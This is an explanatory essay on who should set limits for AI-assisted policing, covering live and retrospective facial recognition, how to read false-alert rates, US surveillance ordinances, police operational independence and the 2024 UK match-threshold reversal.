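# Who should set the limits of AI-assisted policing: elected bodies, police professionals and human override

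## How AI recommendations enter police decisions

In AI-assisted policing, police use software that suggests what an officer should believe or do. These suggestions, or AI recommendations, can be a possible match between two faces, a score for how likely someone is to reoffend, a map of streets to patrol or a draft report. Police forces in Britain, Australia, the United States and much of Europe have used such software. People disagree about who should set its limits: elected bodies such as parliaments and city councils, the police profession, or courts and regulators. They also disagree about whether it is enough for an officer to make the final decision in each case, and whether some decisions should stay with people however accurate the software becomes.

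### The tools

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by, in real time, with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it as of March 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology. Retrospective facial recognition is used after the event. An investigator searches stored photographs for people who resemble the person in an image from a security camera, a doorbell or a phone. British police run more than 25,000 such searches a month on their national database, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

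In a live search, the police already have a warrant, a court order or some other reason to look for a known person, and the software helps them find that person's face in a crowd. A retrospective search usually starts with an unknown face and suggests a name. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, a 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, points out that officers have to check after a live alert that they have stopped the right person, but after a retrospective match they also have to find out whether that person had anything to do with the crime. Mistakes at that stage have put innocent people in jail in the United States.

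A licence plate reader is a camera that records the plates of passing vehicles and checks them against police lists. Hotspot forecasting uses records of past crime to predict where the next offences will happen, so that commanders can send patrols there. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) cites the German system PRECOBS as an example and warns that extra patrols in an area can lead to extra arrests there, which then seem to justify more patrols. Individual risk scores estimate how likely a person is to offend or reoffend. Several US states use one called COMPAS for people who have already been convicted. For AI-drafted reports, a language model writes a first draft from the officer's body camera recording, and the officer corrects and signs it.

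### From watchlist to arrest

The steps from an AI recommendation to its consequences are best documented for live facial recognition. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) sets them out for a railway pilot.

An officer first applies in writing for permission to deploy the system. The authorising officer must be a superintendent or more senior, though an inspector can approve an urgent deployment. The authorising officer must consider whether the deployment is likely to work, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the gain justifies the intrusion on everyone who walks past. They should refuse if ordinary enquiries would find the wanted people just as effectively.

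Staff then assemble the watchlist from photographs the police already hold. British Transport Police expects its list to have several hundred to a few thousand entries. The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial* reported that the list in a recent Western Australian trial had more than 4,000. British forces normally build a list for one deployment and discard it afterwards. However, in LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, Ben Russell, the national policing lead for facial recognition, argued for a national list of high-profile offenders.

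A camera captures a face, and the software reduces it to a set of numbers (a template) and compares that template with the ones on the watchlist, without human involvement. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software raises an alert if the score is above the match threshold. POST gives 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the threshold in some British police systems. The score measures resemblance on one algorithm's own scale, so 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Where to set the threshold is a choice, because a higher one produces fewer false alerts but more missed matches. If no score passes the threshold, the software deletes the template immediately.

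When a score passes the threshold, an operator sees the face from the camera and the photograph from the list. The operator considers whether bad light, a lowered head or a crowded frame may have distorted the result, and logs the alert. An engagement officer, who would approach the person, then makes the final decision on whether to respond. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls this step adjudication in its *Terminology* (2022). Under the railway policy, an alert "should not automatically lead to engagement", but officers are generally expected to approach the person if their review supports the match.

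The officer on the street can learn things the operator could not, such as a person's name, documents or explanation. This doesn't always settle the matter quickly. South West Londoner reported that officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

British Transport Police tells its officers that an alert alone cannot justify arrest, search or detention, and that they should make further checks first. But if the person refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes it is necessary to act before the checks are complete, the officer may use police powers and check as soon as possible afterwards. The silver commander, who has tactical charge of the deployment, can suspend or end it at any point.

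People can intervene when they authorise the deployment, compile the watchlist, set the threshold for an alert, review the alert, speak to the person and decide on an arrest. Nearly all comparisons produce no alert, and people have no chance to intervene in those. Officers can reject a match that the software flags, but they will catch one it missed only if they happen to recognise the face.

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an AI recommendation before it takes effect. Human override is a person's power to reject or change the recommendation in a particular case. A solely automated decision is one with no meaningful human involvement, and most of the argument is about what "meaningful" means. The Home Office maintains that facial recognition "is not automated decision making", because officers and trained operators always decide whether and how to use a match. That accurately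 describes the steps above. Adensamer and Klausner, writing about European data protection rules for the police, apply a stricter standard, under which the person in the loop has to understand the output well enough to exert real control over it. By that standard, an operator who approved every alert at a glance would be only nominally in the loop.

### Four decisions

The assurance that an officer always decides covers one decision out of four, and the debate often runs them together.

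Someone has to decide whether a police force may use an AI tool at all. Police in Western Australia ran their live facial recognition trial on the basis that existing powers covered it, and Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* recorded a warning from the state's privacy watchdog. British forces have relied on common law and general statutes, and no Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reported that the UK government announced plans for such an Act in November 2026, together with a regulator able to pause deployments. San Francisco, Boston and Portland had instead banned the software by 2021.

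A force that has the cameras must still decide what to use them for. British Transport Police left missing people off its watchlists at the start of its pilot, while the Western Australian police included them. In England and Wales, the authorising officer approves the criteria for each list, and the College of Policing advises in *Watchlist* that these should be specific to an operation or a defined policing objective. A town could, without contradiction, accept a search for people wanted for rape and reject one for people who had missed a court date, even if both searches used the same van and had the same error rate.

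Using the system also means choosing its settings: the threshold, the length of the list, the position of the cameras and the error rate that the force will tolerate. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, which is national guidance, leaves each force to set its target false alert rate in its own policy. An immigration enforcement trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead used a target of 0.1% and a threshold of 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The cameras scanned about 7,500 faces, so the target would have allowed seven false alerts; there were none. Settings can also affect fairness. The Home Office cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which found no statistically significant difference in performance by age, gender or ethnicity "at the settings police use". A force that lowered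 its threshold could not rely on that finding without new tests.

Human override applies to the decision whether to act in a single case. An engagement officer can decline to stop a man who looks nothing like the photograph, but has no say over who is on the watchlist or how high the threshold is set. Having an officer check every alert therefore doesn't address the objection that the watchlist is too broad.

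### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Western Australia's trial ended on 31 October 2026, after 100 deployments. In Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the force counts 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. It gives the error rate as 0.00065% and takes this as a sign of high accuracy. The figure is the nine errors divided by all the faces. Divided by the alerts, the same nine errors come to 3.1%. (An interim count of about 905,000 faces, 209 alerts and 8 errors had worked out at 0.0009% of scans and 3.8% of alerts.)

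The College of Policing, following an international standard, defines the false alert rate as the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. This rate is useful to a passer-by who wants to know how likely the cameras are to flag her by mistake. An officer looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which is the number of false alerts divided by the total number of alerts.

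The rates differed widely between two other deployments. London's Metropolitan Police had 10 false alerts among 2,077 in 2024–25. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces on the railways between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, which used material obtained by Liberty Investigates.

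| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, per face | Wrong, per alert | Arrests from alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% | 122 |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% | 962 |
| British Transport Police, February–July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% | 0 |

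The railway trial had the fewest false alerts per face scanned of the three. Its only alert was false, which makes its false-alert rate 100%, but one alert is too few to judge by. The force said it had deliberately started with a limited watchlist.

The reason for the gap is the base rate, meaning how common the people on the list are in the crowd. Let *N* people pass the cameras, of whom *w* are on the watchlist. Let *f* be the false alert rate per passer-by and *t* the true recognition rate, the share of passing watchlist members for whom the system correctly raises an alert. The share of alerts that are wrong is then

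*fN* / (*fN* + *tw*).

In Home Office tests, the system found 89% of the listed people who passed the camera (*t*), and with a list of 10,000 images it wrongly flagged at worst 1 in 6,000 passers-by (*f*). At those rates, a crowd of 60,000 would produce about 10 false alerts. If 100 people on the list are in the crowd, the system finds 89 of them, and roughly a tenth of all alerts are wrong. With the same software and threshold, more than half are wrong if only 10 listed people are there, and over 90% if there is just one. Forces have had far fewer false alerts than this in practice, but the share of alerts that are wrong still depends on who is in the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian system raised 15 alerts from 223,749 faces, about one in 15,000, compared with one in 4,700 over the whole trial. If errors had occurred there at the trial's average rate, one or two of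 those 15 alerts would have been wrong, or about 10%.

Critics can also choose a misleading figure. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, pointed out in IT Brief Australia that a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 100 false alarms for every 100,000 people. The arithmetic is correct, and the rate is a real policy target, as Holyhead shows. But the Western Australian trial reported nine false alerts, whereas a 0.1% rate would have produced about 1,380.

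Neither rate measures missed matches or shows who bears the errors. Forces cannot tell from a deployment how many people on the list walked past unnoticed, so they sometimes put police staff on a special test list and send them through the crowd. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to establish a bias or rule one out.

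The rates also don't show what officers did next. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each and arrested none of them. These details are better evidence about the human check than any percentage, although they come from the force itself.

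A correct alert shows, at most, that the person in the street is the person in the photograph, not that a stop was justified. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests, fewer than half. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* makes the related complaint that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. In Western Australia, officers identified and approached 146 registered sex offenders and made 122 arrests.

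Police respond that many of these people are under court orders and that checking on them is part of the job. In Lewisham, in south London, an alert led officers to a registered sex offender whose phone had a private browsing application that his court order forbade, and he went to prison for 20 months. But another man on the same list might have kept to every condition for years, and stopping him would also be counted as a correct alert. A lower error rate would not settle whether police should stop him, because that depends on what the watchlist is for.

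## The case for limits set by elected bodies

One view is that voters, through their elected representatives, should decide what a watchlist is for before the police switch on the cameras. Friedman and Ponomarenko (2015), two legal scholars at New York University, make this argument for American policing as a whole in *Democratic Policing*.

### Permission before use

Friedman and Ponomarenko consider the police the least regulated part of government and, because police can watch people and use force against them, the most dangerous to liberty. An ordinary federal agency that wants to make a rule affecting people's rights must publish a draft, invite comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. Police departments mostly work under old statutes that tell them, in general terms, to enforce the criminal law. Once legislatures have granted that power, "we cross our fingers", as Friedman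 put it in NYU Law Magazine.

Part of the explanation is legal doctrine, which treats police methods as enforcement of existing law and so exempts them from the duty to consult. Another part is that party machines once controlled many American police departments, and the resulting corruption and incompetence led the country to give the police a great deal of autonomy. Elected officials now have little reason to take it back, since voters may blame them if crime rises. Friedman and Ponomarenko want general rules, made in public, which would give no politician a say in who gets arrested. Such rules would leave room for operational independence, the principle that politicians may not direct police decisions in particular cases.

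In *Democratic Accountability and Policing*, Ponomarenko and Friedman use "front-end" accountability to mean that the public has a say in the rules before anyone acts on them. Lawsuits, complaints and the exclusion of evidence at trial are forms of back-end accountability, which applies after something has gone wrong.

Court review after the fact works badly for mass surveillance. Many of the people whose faces or number plates pass through a police system never find out. If one does sue, an American court will mainly ask whether the Constitution allowed what the police did, not whether the system works well enough to justify its cost. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but recording people in a public street may not count as a "search", in which case the court has nothing to review.

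Some state courts already require police to have legislative permission in advance. In Utah, highway patrol officers caught a driver named Sims with a kilogram of cocaine at a roadblock. The state's courts threw out the evidence because a statute that let the patrol regulate traffic did not authorise it to stop drivers without suspicion. Friedman and Ponomarenko want other courts to follow. They think general statutes are weakest as authority when police act on large numbers of people without suspecting any of them, and when police use technology that legislators could not have foreseen. Live facial recognition fits both descriptions. A retrospective search fits the second more clearly than the first, since the investigator starts with an image of a particular person.

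The second part of the argument concerns expertise. In 1990 the US Supreme Court upheld drink-driving checkpoints in Michigan, partly on the ground that officials understood the trade-offs better than judges did. Friedman and Ponomarenko call the Court "exactly half right". They agree that judges should not choose police methods, but police have no special skill in weighing one group's privacy against another's safety, and nobody has an objective measure of how intrusive a street full of cameras is. A senior detective in Western Australia may know better than anyone how long the arrests from the trial there would have taken by other means, but the detective's opinion on whether those arrests justified more than a million face scans counts for no more than any other citizen's.

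Friedman and Ponomarenko would still let the police withhold operational details, such as where officers hide a listening device. They would publish the rules on which crimes justify using one, what suspicion officers need and who must approve it.

### How a surveillance ordinance works

A surveillance ordinance puts this theory into local law by requiring an elected council's approval before police acquire or use surveillance technology. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote the model ordinance that campaigners propose in different cities. The ACLU of Georgia counts 26 jurisdictions with such laws, covering nearly 18 million people. The details vary, but the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024) sets out the full design.

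Police need approval early, before they apply for a grant, accept a donation, borrow equipment or invite companies to make proposals. Grants matter because they let a department buy equipment without asking the council for money. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*, police have spent hundreds of millions of dollars of federal anti-terrorism money on surveillance equipment, usually without public debate.

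The department then writes two documents. The surveillance impact report explains how the technology works, what it is for, where the police will use it, what it costs, how it could harm civil liberties and how the police will prevent that. The surveillance use policy sets out what officers may and may not do with the technology, how long they keep the data, who else can see it, who audits the system and how people can complain. Both documents are legally enforceable, so a department that promises to delete recordings after a month must do so.

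The department must post both documents online for at least 21 days before a public hearing, where residents can testify in person or in writing. The council can ask for revisions before it votes. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties and that its use will not have a disparate impact on any group.

The council must review its permission every year. The department first reports how it used the technology, in which neighbourhoods, with whom it shared data, what complaints it received, what rules its staff broke and what the system cost. It holds a public meeting on the report within 30 days. The council must then decide whether the technology still meets the original standard, and if it doesn't, must stop its use or change the policy. Tools the police had before the law passed go through the same process.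 The department has 120 days to submit them, and must switch them off if the council has not approved them within a further 180 days.

Anyone can sue over a violation, and those who win recover their legal fees. The city must delete data it collected in breach of the law and cannot use it as evidence. Knowingly breaking the law is a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500 for each violation.

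The model covers licence plate readers, facial recognition and predictive policing software by name. Software that drafts police reports from body camera audio is not listed, but it probably falls under the general definition, which includes software that processes audio linked to an identifiable person. A risk score calculated only from old arrest records is a harder case, because the model exempts databases that contain no surveillance data. The model does not cover state or federal agencies.

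ACLU of Missouri's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* stresses that none of this amounts to a ban. A council can still approve the technology. Austin, Texas, adopted an ordinance of this kind in April 2026, and its sponsor told colleagues on the council's message board that it "cannot answer those challenging questions for us", as Austin City Council's *Item 29* records. The sponsor thought the ordinance could give them reliable information to base their answers on.

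### Which elected body, and which board

Elected bodies have very different powers. A national or state legislature can make one law for every force in its territory, including forces in towns that lack the capacity to write their own. The United States has nearly 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and Friedman and Ponomarenko report that the median local department has eight full-time officers. A town of that size can copy a model rule, but it is unlikely to assess an algorithm. Legislatures can also create rights that individual councils cannot vote away. But a legislature will rarely examine a single city's camera contract.

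A city council can look at the contract. It usually controls the police budget and can attach conditions to the money, and residents can attend its meetings. Its authority stops at the city boundary, so it cannot decide what a neighbouring force does with shared data.

Most forces in England and Wales outside London answer to an elected police and crime commissioner, a post the government plans to abolish in 2028. The commissioner sets the budget and priorities and can dismiss the chief constable, but cannot direct operations. American sheriffs are also elected, and they run their forces themselves. In both cases voters choose a person every few years on their whole record, and can't use that vote to approve number plate cameras while rejecting facial recognition. For this reason Friedman and Ponomarenko don't accept the election of sheriffs as a substitute for specific rules.

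A civilian oversight board is a group of people from outside the police that reviews police policy or conduct. Some boards have binding powers, such as the board of five civilians that sets policy for the Los Angeles police department. It consulted residents and privacy experts before it wrote the rules for body cameras. Its members are not elected, so voters control it only indirectly. Seattle's Community Police Commission can only make recommendations to the department and the council. Oakland combines expert review with a vote by elected officials. ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* describes an ordinance under which police proposals go to a Privacy Advisory Commission as well as the City Council.

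Friedman notes that the Fraternal Order of Police, an American police union, praised citizen advisory boards but condemned civilian review boards as unhelpful. He takes this as a sign that officers welcome a public say in the rules before police act. The union may also find advisory boards less threatening because the chief can ignore their advice.

Boards also have to put the subject on their agenda. In *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, Sampson writes that Britain's data regulator found facial recognition was not always a standing item for police accountability boards. Sampson is a former UK biometrics commissioner who now sits on the board of Facewatch, a facial recognition company.

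### Evidence before the vote

The ACLU model was written for surveillance in general and requires little information about how well AI works. A department must describe possible harms, but it doesn't have to supply error rates or test results, or show that officers can recognise a bad recommendation. A council could demand all of this on its own initiative.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, would make the agency supply that evidence whenever it wants to use an algorithm in a high-stakes decision. Green doubts that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes and proposes "institutional oversight", in which the agency would have to justify the tool in writing and a democratic body would then have to approve it.

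The written justification begins with red lines, meaning uses so harmful that better accuracy would not excuse them. Green puts police facial recognition and predictive policing in this category. For other tools, the agency must consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness is established through rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, with the code and training data open to inspection. Decisions with higher stakes require stricter standards.

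Software can do most of the work if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgement. People should decide without the software if it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement. In cases between these two, Green would also leave the decision to people unless experiments show that the software improves it. Checking a number plate against a list of stolen cars needs little judgement, while deciding whether to arrest a carer who has missed one court date needs much more.

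Any human check has to pass its own test. Members of the public would first use the tool in a laboratory study, which is quick and shows where people go wrong. Police officers would then do the same. The agency could adopt the tool only if the results suggested that it improved decisions and that people could oversee it as intended. Afterwards, the agency would monitor how staff used it, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

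Green wants a signed justification partly to put responsibility on the people who choose the tools. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible, because they had put the system into use. A signed justification would make their responsibility harder to deny.

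Green suggests that cities model the vote on the surveillance ordinance of Cambridge, Massachusetts. State and federal agencies would publish a draft and invite comments. That is a weaker safeguard because, as Friedman and Ponomarenko explained in Gotham Gazette, an agency has to respond to public opinion but does not have to follow it.

Most police departments also could not run the experiments themselves. A force with eight officers cannot conduct a laboratory study, so a state body or a large city would have to test tools for the others. This would be a sensible way to divide the work, though the results might not transfer to a department with different training and crime.

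### When the majority doesn't bear the cost

Green's red lines are a problem for anyone who wants elected bodies to have the last word. A council might vote for a tool that Green would ban, perhaps because its voters expect the cameras to be used on other people.

New York's stop-and-frisk programme is an uncomfortable example for the democratic case. Police stopped very large numbers of people, mostly in high-crime neighbourhoods, and searched some of them. The elected mayor, Michael Bloomberg, defended the programme and argued that the small number of weapons found showed it was deterring people from carrying them. In 2013 a federal judge found that the police had violated the rights of potentially hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers. Friedman and Ponomarenko count the programme among the failures of democratic accountability, and no legislature had approved it in detail, but the elected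 mayor knew about it and supported it.

They reply that the people who live with heavy policing have strong opinions about it and no formal way to express them. In Chicago, attendance at meetings between police and residents was highest in mostly African American areas and in areas with lower incomes and more crime. Publicity can also help. In 2008 a court forced New York's police to release data on their stop programme, and the resulting public scrutiny contributed to a backlash against the programme. But attendance alone doesn't bring influence. Chicago's district advisory committees achieved little, partly because the police kept them out of planning.

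Besides inviting people to speak, the ACLU model requires a committee, with strong representation from communities that have historically faced heavy surveillance, to report each year on who bears the burden. The department must also report each year where it used each tool, by census tract. The council may not approve a tool that has a disparate impact on any group. Read literally, that condition would rule out most systems that send patrols to particular streets. A council that wants such a system will be tempted to read the condition loosely. The minority's real protection is then the right to sue, because the council answers to the majority.

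The *Statement of Principles on Democratic Policing* (2017), from the Policing Project, which Friedman founded, concedes that it can be hard to say who speaks for "the community". A neighbourhood where many people are arrested may also have many victims of crime, and the two groups may want different things.

A vote is not enough to make a policy fair to everyone who lives under it. This is why people need rights that no council can override, and Friedman and Ponomarenko would keep constitutional review by the courts for this purpose. The risk of unfairness is a poor reason to leave the decision with the police, though, because the minority cannot vote them out.

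### What councillors can be expected to know

Most councillors are not statisticians, and they have much else to read. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act* (2026) reported that one council member complained during the debate of having three days to understand a 17-page policy. An inexperienced councillor might also mistake an error rate per face scanned for the share of alerts that are wrong.

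Supporters of the ordinances answer that the council's job is to decide what the city wants and will tolerate, and that experts can handle the rest, including auditing the code. Oakland's privacy commission exists to provide some of that expertise. The ACLU of Northern California's *Seeing Through Surveillance* offers policymakers worksheets for questioning proposals, including those for AI systems. Friedman and Ponomarenko add that expert knowledge is incomplete too, and that officials need to hear from the people a policy will affect.

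This argument is convincing for choices on which anyone can have a considered opinion, such as whether a watchlist should include people who have missed a court date, but less so for technical settings. Hardly anyone on a council could say whether the match threshold should be 0.60 or 0.64, though a council could state how many wrong stops it would tolerate for each correct one and leave technicians to find the setting that achieves this.

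That only works if the figures are reliable, and under the ACLU model, the department that wants the tool writes the impact report. The model doesn't require independent tests. A council without technical staff would have trouble noticing what the report left out. This is the best argument for adding Green's requirements to the ordinance.

### Delay, and functions added after the vote

Approval takes time. An early version of the model, from ACLU of Northern California (2014), required departments to submit their documents at least 45 days before the hearing and the council to publish them at least 30 days before. The City of Sebastopol (2022), in California, uses the same periods. The ACLU's 2024 version requires 21 days of publication, but drafting the documents and getting onto the council's agenda will add to that. The Policing Project's *Authorized Policing Technology (APT) Act*, a draft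 statute, simplifies the ACLU's requirements to encourage more places to adopt them.

Waiting a few weeks for council approval is reasonable for a camera network that may stay up for a decade, but too long when a child is missing. The ACLU model makes an exception only for a declared state of emergency. The City of Cambridge (2019) lets police use a technology in urgent circumstances and report it afterwards. This broader exception is more practical, but the police initially decide what is urgent, so the council has to check later that they are not using the exception routinely.

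Software can change after the council has approved it. A vendor might sell a city ordinary cameras and add face matching a year later through an update, with no new purchase to trigger a vote. The ACLU model requires fresh approval for any use "for a purpose or in a manner not previously approved". Austin's ordinance also applies when a department wants to use existing technology in a new way, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers* (2026). Seattle's council approved a camera pilot for three areas in 2024, voted again on an expansion in 2025 and required evaluations in 2026 and 2027, according to Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025).

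The weak point is deciding which updates count as new technology. Under the ACLU model, an updated product needs separate approval as a new technology only if its capabilities differ from the approved version "in any significant way". Adding face matching would clearly count, but switching to a more sensitive matching algorithm might not, even though it could change how many people officers stop by mistake. The department will usually judge this first, perhaps relying on the vendor's description of the update. A use policy could solve much of this problem by naming the approved software version and requiring the department to report every change to it.

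## The case for limits set by the police profession

Some people would leave most decisions about AI tools to the police. Parliament would make the law, and the profession would decide how to use AI within it, through its chief officers, its training body and its own codes.

### What officers know

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024. Its first 76 deployments produced four false alerts, all of which the force traced to poor-quality images in the system. The supplier then recalibrated the software to reject such images. Few councils would have thought to write a rule about image quality before deployment, and the force did not have to wait for one to address the problem.

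Match thresholds raise the same difficulty, since a statutory threshold of 0.6 might be too strict for one algorithm and too lax for another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) notes that the right threshold may also depend on the quality of the images police use.

Police also learn by using a tool. At the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival in London, 95 of 96 live facial recognition alerts were false. At the 2025 carnival, 96 of 98 were correct, according to *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025), which covers an analysis by the consultancy Leapwise. Better algorithms probably account for much of the change, but a strict rule written after the 2017 carnival might have ended the programme before it became accurate.

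The best-known account of why rules can't cover every case is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He wrote about police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have too little time for each case. He argued that their situations vary too much for a rulebook, and that they need to use judgement about the person in front of them. Adding rules doesn't remove this need, because workers with a thick and partly contradictory rulebook have to choose which rules to apply. If a man produces identity documents after an alert, no rule can determine whether the officer should believe him, so she has to judge for herself.

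This is a good reason to give officers on the street some discretion, whoever writes the rules. It is a much weaker reason to let senior officers choose the match threshold, because they set it at a desk, in advance, for every case.

### Independence from politicians

The other main argument is that politicians might use the police against their opponents. In 1959 the chief constable of Nottingham, Athelstan Popkess, was investigating members of the city council. The council's watch committee, which oversaw the police, asked him for a report and suspended him when he refused. The home secretary had him reinstated. AI tools could make such interference easier to hide. A council leader with power over a watchlist could add a rival's supporters to it or remove a donor's son.

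The usual legal authority for operational independence in England is *R v Metropolitan Police Commissioner, ex parte Blackburn* (1968). The commissioner had confidentially instructed senior officers not to enforce the gambling laws in London's gaming clubs in most circumstances, and Raymond Blackburn, a former MP, asked the courts to make him enforce them. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning said that a chief officer was "answerable to the law and to the law alone", and that no minister or police authority could tell him to watch a particular place or prosecute a particular man.

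The commissioner agreed to withdraw the instruction, so the court made no order. But Denning added that the courts could intervene if a chief constable decided never to prosecute a whole class of offence, such as thefts below £100. The case people cite for police independence therefore concerned a secret general policy that the court treated as open to challenge. The legal scholar Laurence Lustgarten argued in *The Governance of Police* (1986) that even Denning's statement about politicians had little support in precedent, because the earlier cases concerned who was liable for a constable's wrongful acts.

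The Patten report, *A New Beginning* (1999), proposed replacing "operational independence" with "operational responsibility" in Northern Ireland after the Good Friday Agreement. The commission thought "independence" suggested that chief constables need not explain themselves. Under its proposal, a chief constable would still take operational decisions without direction from politicians, but would have to account for them afterwards. A policing board could demand reports and start inquiries, and the chief constable could object only on narrow grounds such as national security.

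Under that arrangement, a chief constable could deploy the cameras after a stabbing without asking anyone first, then show the board the watchlist criteria, the alerts and the results. The police could act quickly, but the board could do nothing for people the cameras had already scanned. Friedman and Ponomarenko would count this as back-end accountability and still want public rules set beforehand.

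### Which rules are binding

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which brings together the chief officers of British forces, adopted a covenant on AI in 2023. It commits forces to broad principles, including that their use of AI should be lawful, transparent and explainable. In its more practical *AI Playbook for Policing* (2025), the council advises forces to work out which groups a tool could affect differently and to look for racial disparities when they evaluate it, according to Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*. They add that such guidelines contain little on how to evaluate a tool, and that forces rarely carry out evaluations or publish the results.

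Neither document is law, and Jorgensen and colleagues call the British approach "primarily voluntary". Central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, but police forces don't have to. Forces had published only two records by 2025.

College of Policing guidance carries more weight, because forces should take it into account and need a good reason to depart from it, but it still leaves them many choices. A force's own policy binds its officers and staff more strictly. Essex Police, for example, requires them to follow its live facial recognition policy. Officers who ignore such a policy risk discipline, but the chief constable can rewrite it. Some forces have no local policy on retrospective facial recognition, according to *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a Biometric Update article on a national inspection. The inspectors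 want every force to have one by the middle of 2027.

Forces also decide for themselves whether to let officers run face searches on their phones. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* quotes a statement that this remains "a matter for individual police forces". Merseyside Police, which had the software on 125 officers' phones in a pilot area, relies on its common law duties to prevent crime and keep order.

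In January 2026, the Home Office announced Police.AI, a national centre to build, test and assure AI models for the police. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the same package included £115 million over three years to identify, test and expand new AI tools. The centre could do the testing that small forces cannot, but it would also be checking models it had built itself.

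### The threshold that chiefs raised and then lowered

Police chiefs had to weigh fairness against usefulness in 2024, when tests found bias in the Police National Database. Forces across Britain use the database, with software from Cognitec, for retrospective searches of about 19 million custody photographs.

The tests, which the Home Office commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, showed that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on NPCC documents, that chiefs learned of this in September 2024. The NPCC then ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a "once effective tactic"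 was now of little use, and the NPCC lowered the threshold.

The safeguard lasted only weeks, though accounts of the timing differ. Wilding and Boffey say it was reversed the month after the order. According to the inspectors, as reported by Biometric Update, the NPCC told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month.

Police made around 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024. At that rate, the higher threshold would have left nearly 9,000 more searches a month without a result. Some of the lost results would have pointed to real offenders, so the forces' objection was serious.

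The National Physical Laboratory's published report shows the errors a lower threshold can cause. The laboratory compared photographs of 401 volunteers with a database of about 180,000 custody images. The database included the volunteer's own photograph in some searches but not in others, where any match was therefore false.

| Result | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches, white volunteers | 0.04% | 0% |
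| False matches, Asian volunteers | 4.0% | 0% |
| False matches, Black volunteers | 5.5% | 0% |
| False matches, Black women | 9.9% | 0% |

A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because they resemble the unknown person in the submitted image.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software still found the right person in 91.9% of searches where that person was in the database, compared with 99.9% when the laboratory applied no threshold. It no longer suggested the wrong people, but some unfairness remained because it found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

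These figures make the fall from 56% to 14% harder to interpret. If the 2024 threshold was close to 0.9 and police images were as clear as the volunteers' photographs, the forces would have lost few correct matches, and most of the lost results would have been false. But police images are often much worse, and a blurred image can lower the score of a correct match, so the forces may have lost many good leads.

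The chiefs could have sampled the lost results and checked how many showed the right person. Neither Wilding and Boffey nor Biometric Update mentions such a check. The inspectors also found that forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from retrospective searches. The claim to operational knowledge is weak here because the police hadn't collected evidence to support it.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) relies on human judgment. A trained operator and an investigator must both review each possible match and look for other evidence, and police reissued their guidance to remind users of this. Inspectors later found that investigators did not always look for that evidence before they acted, but couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

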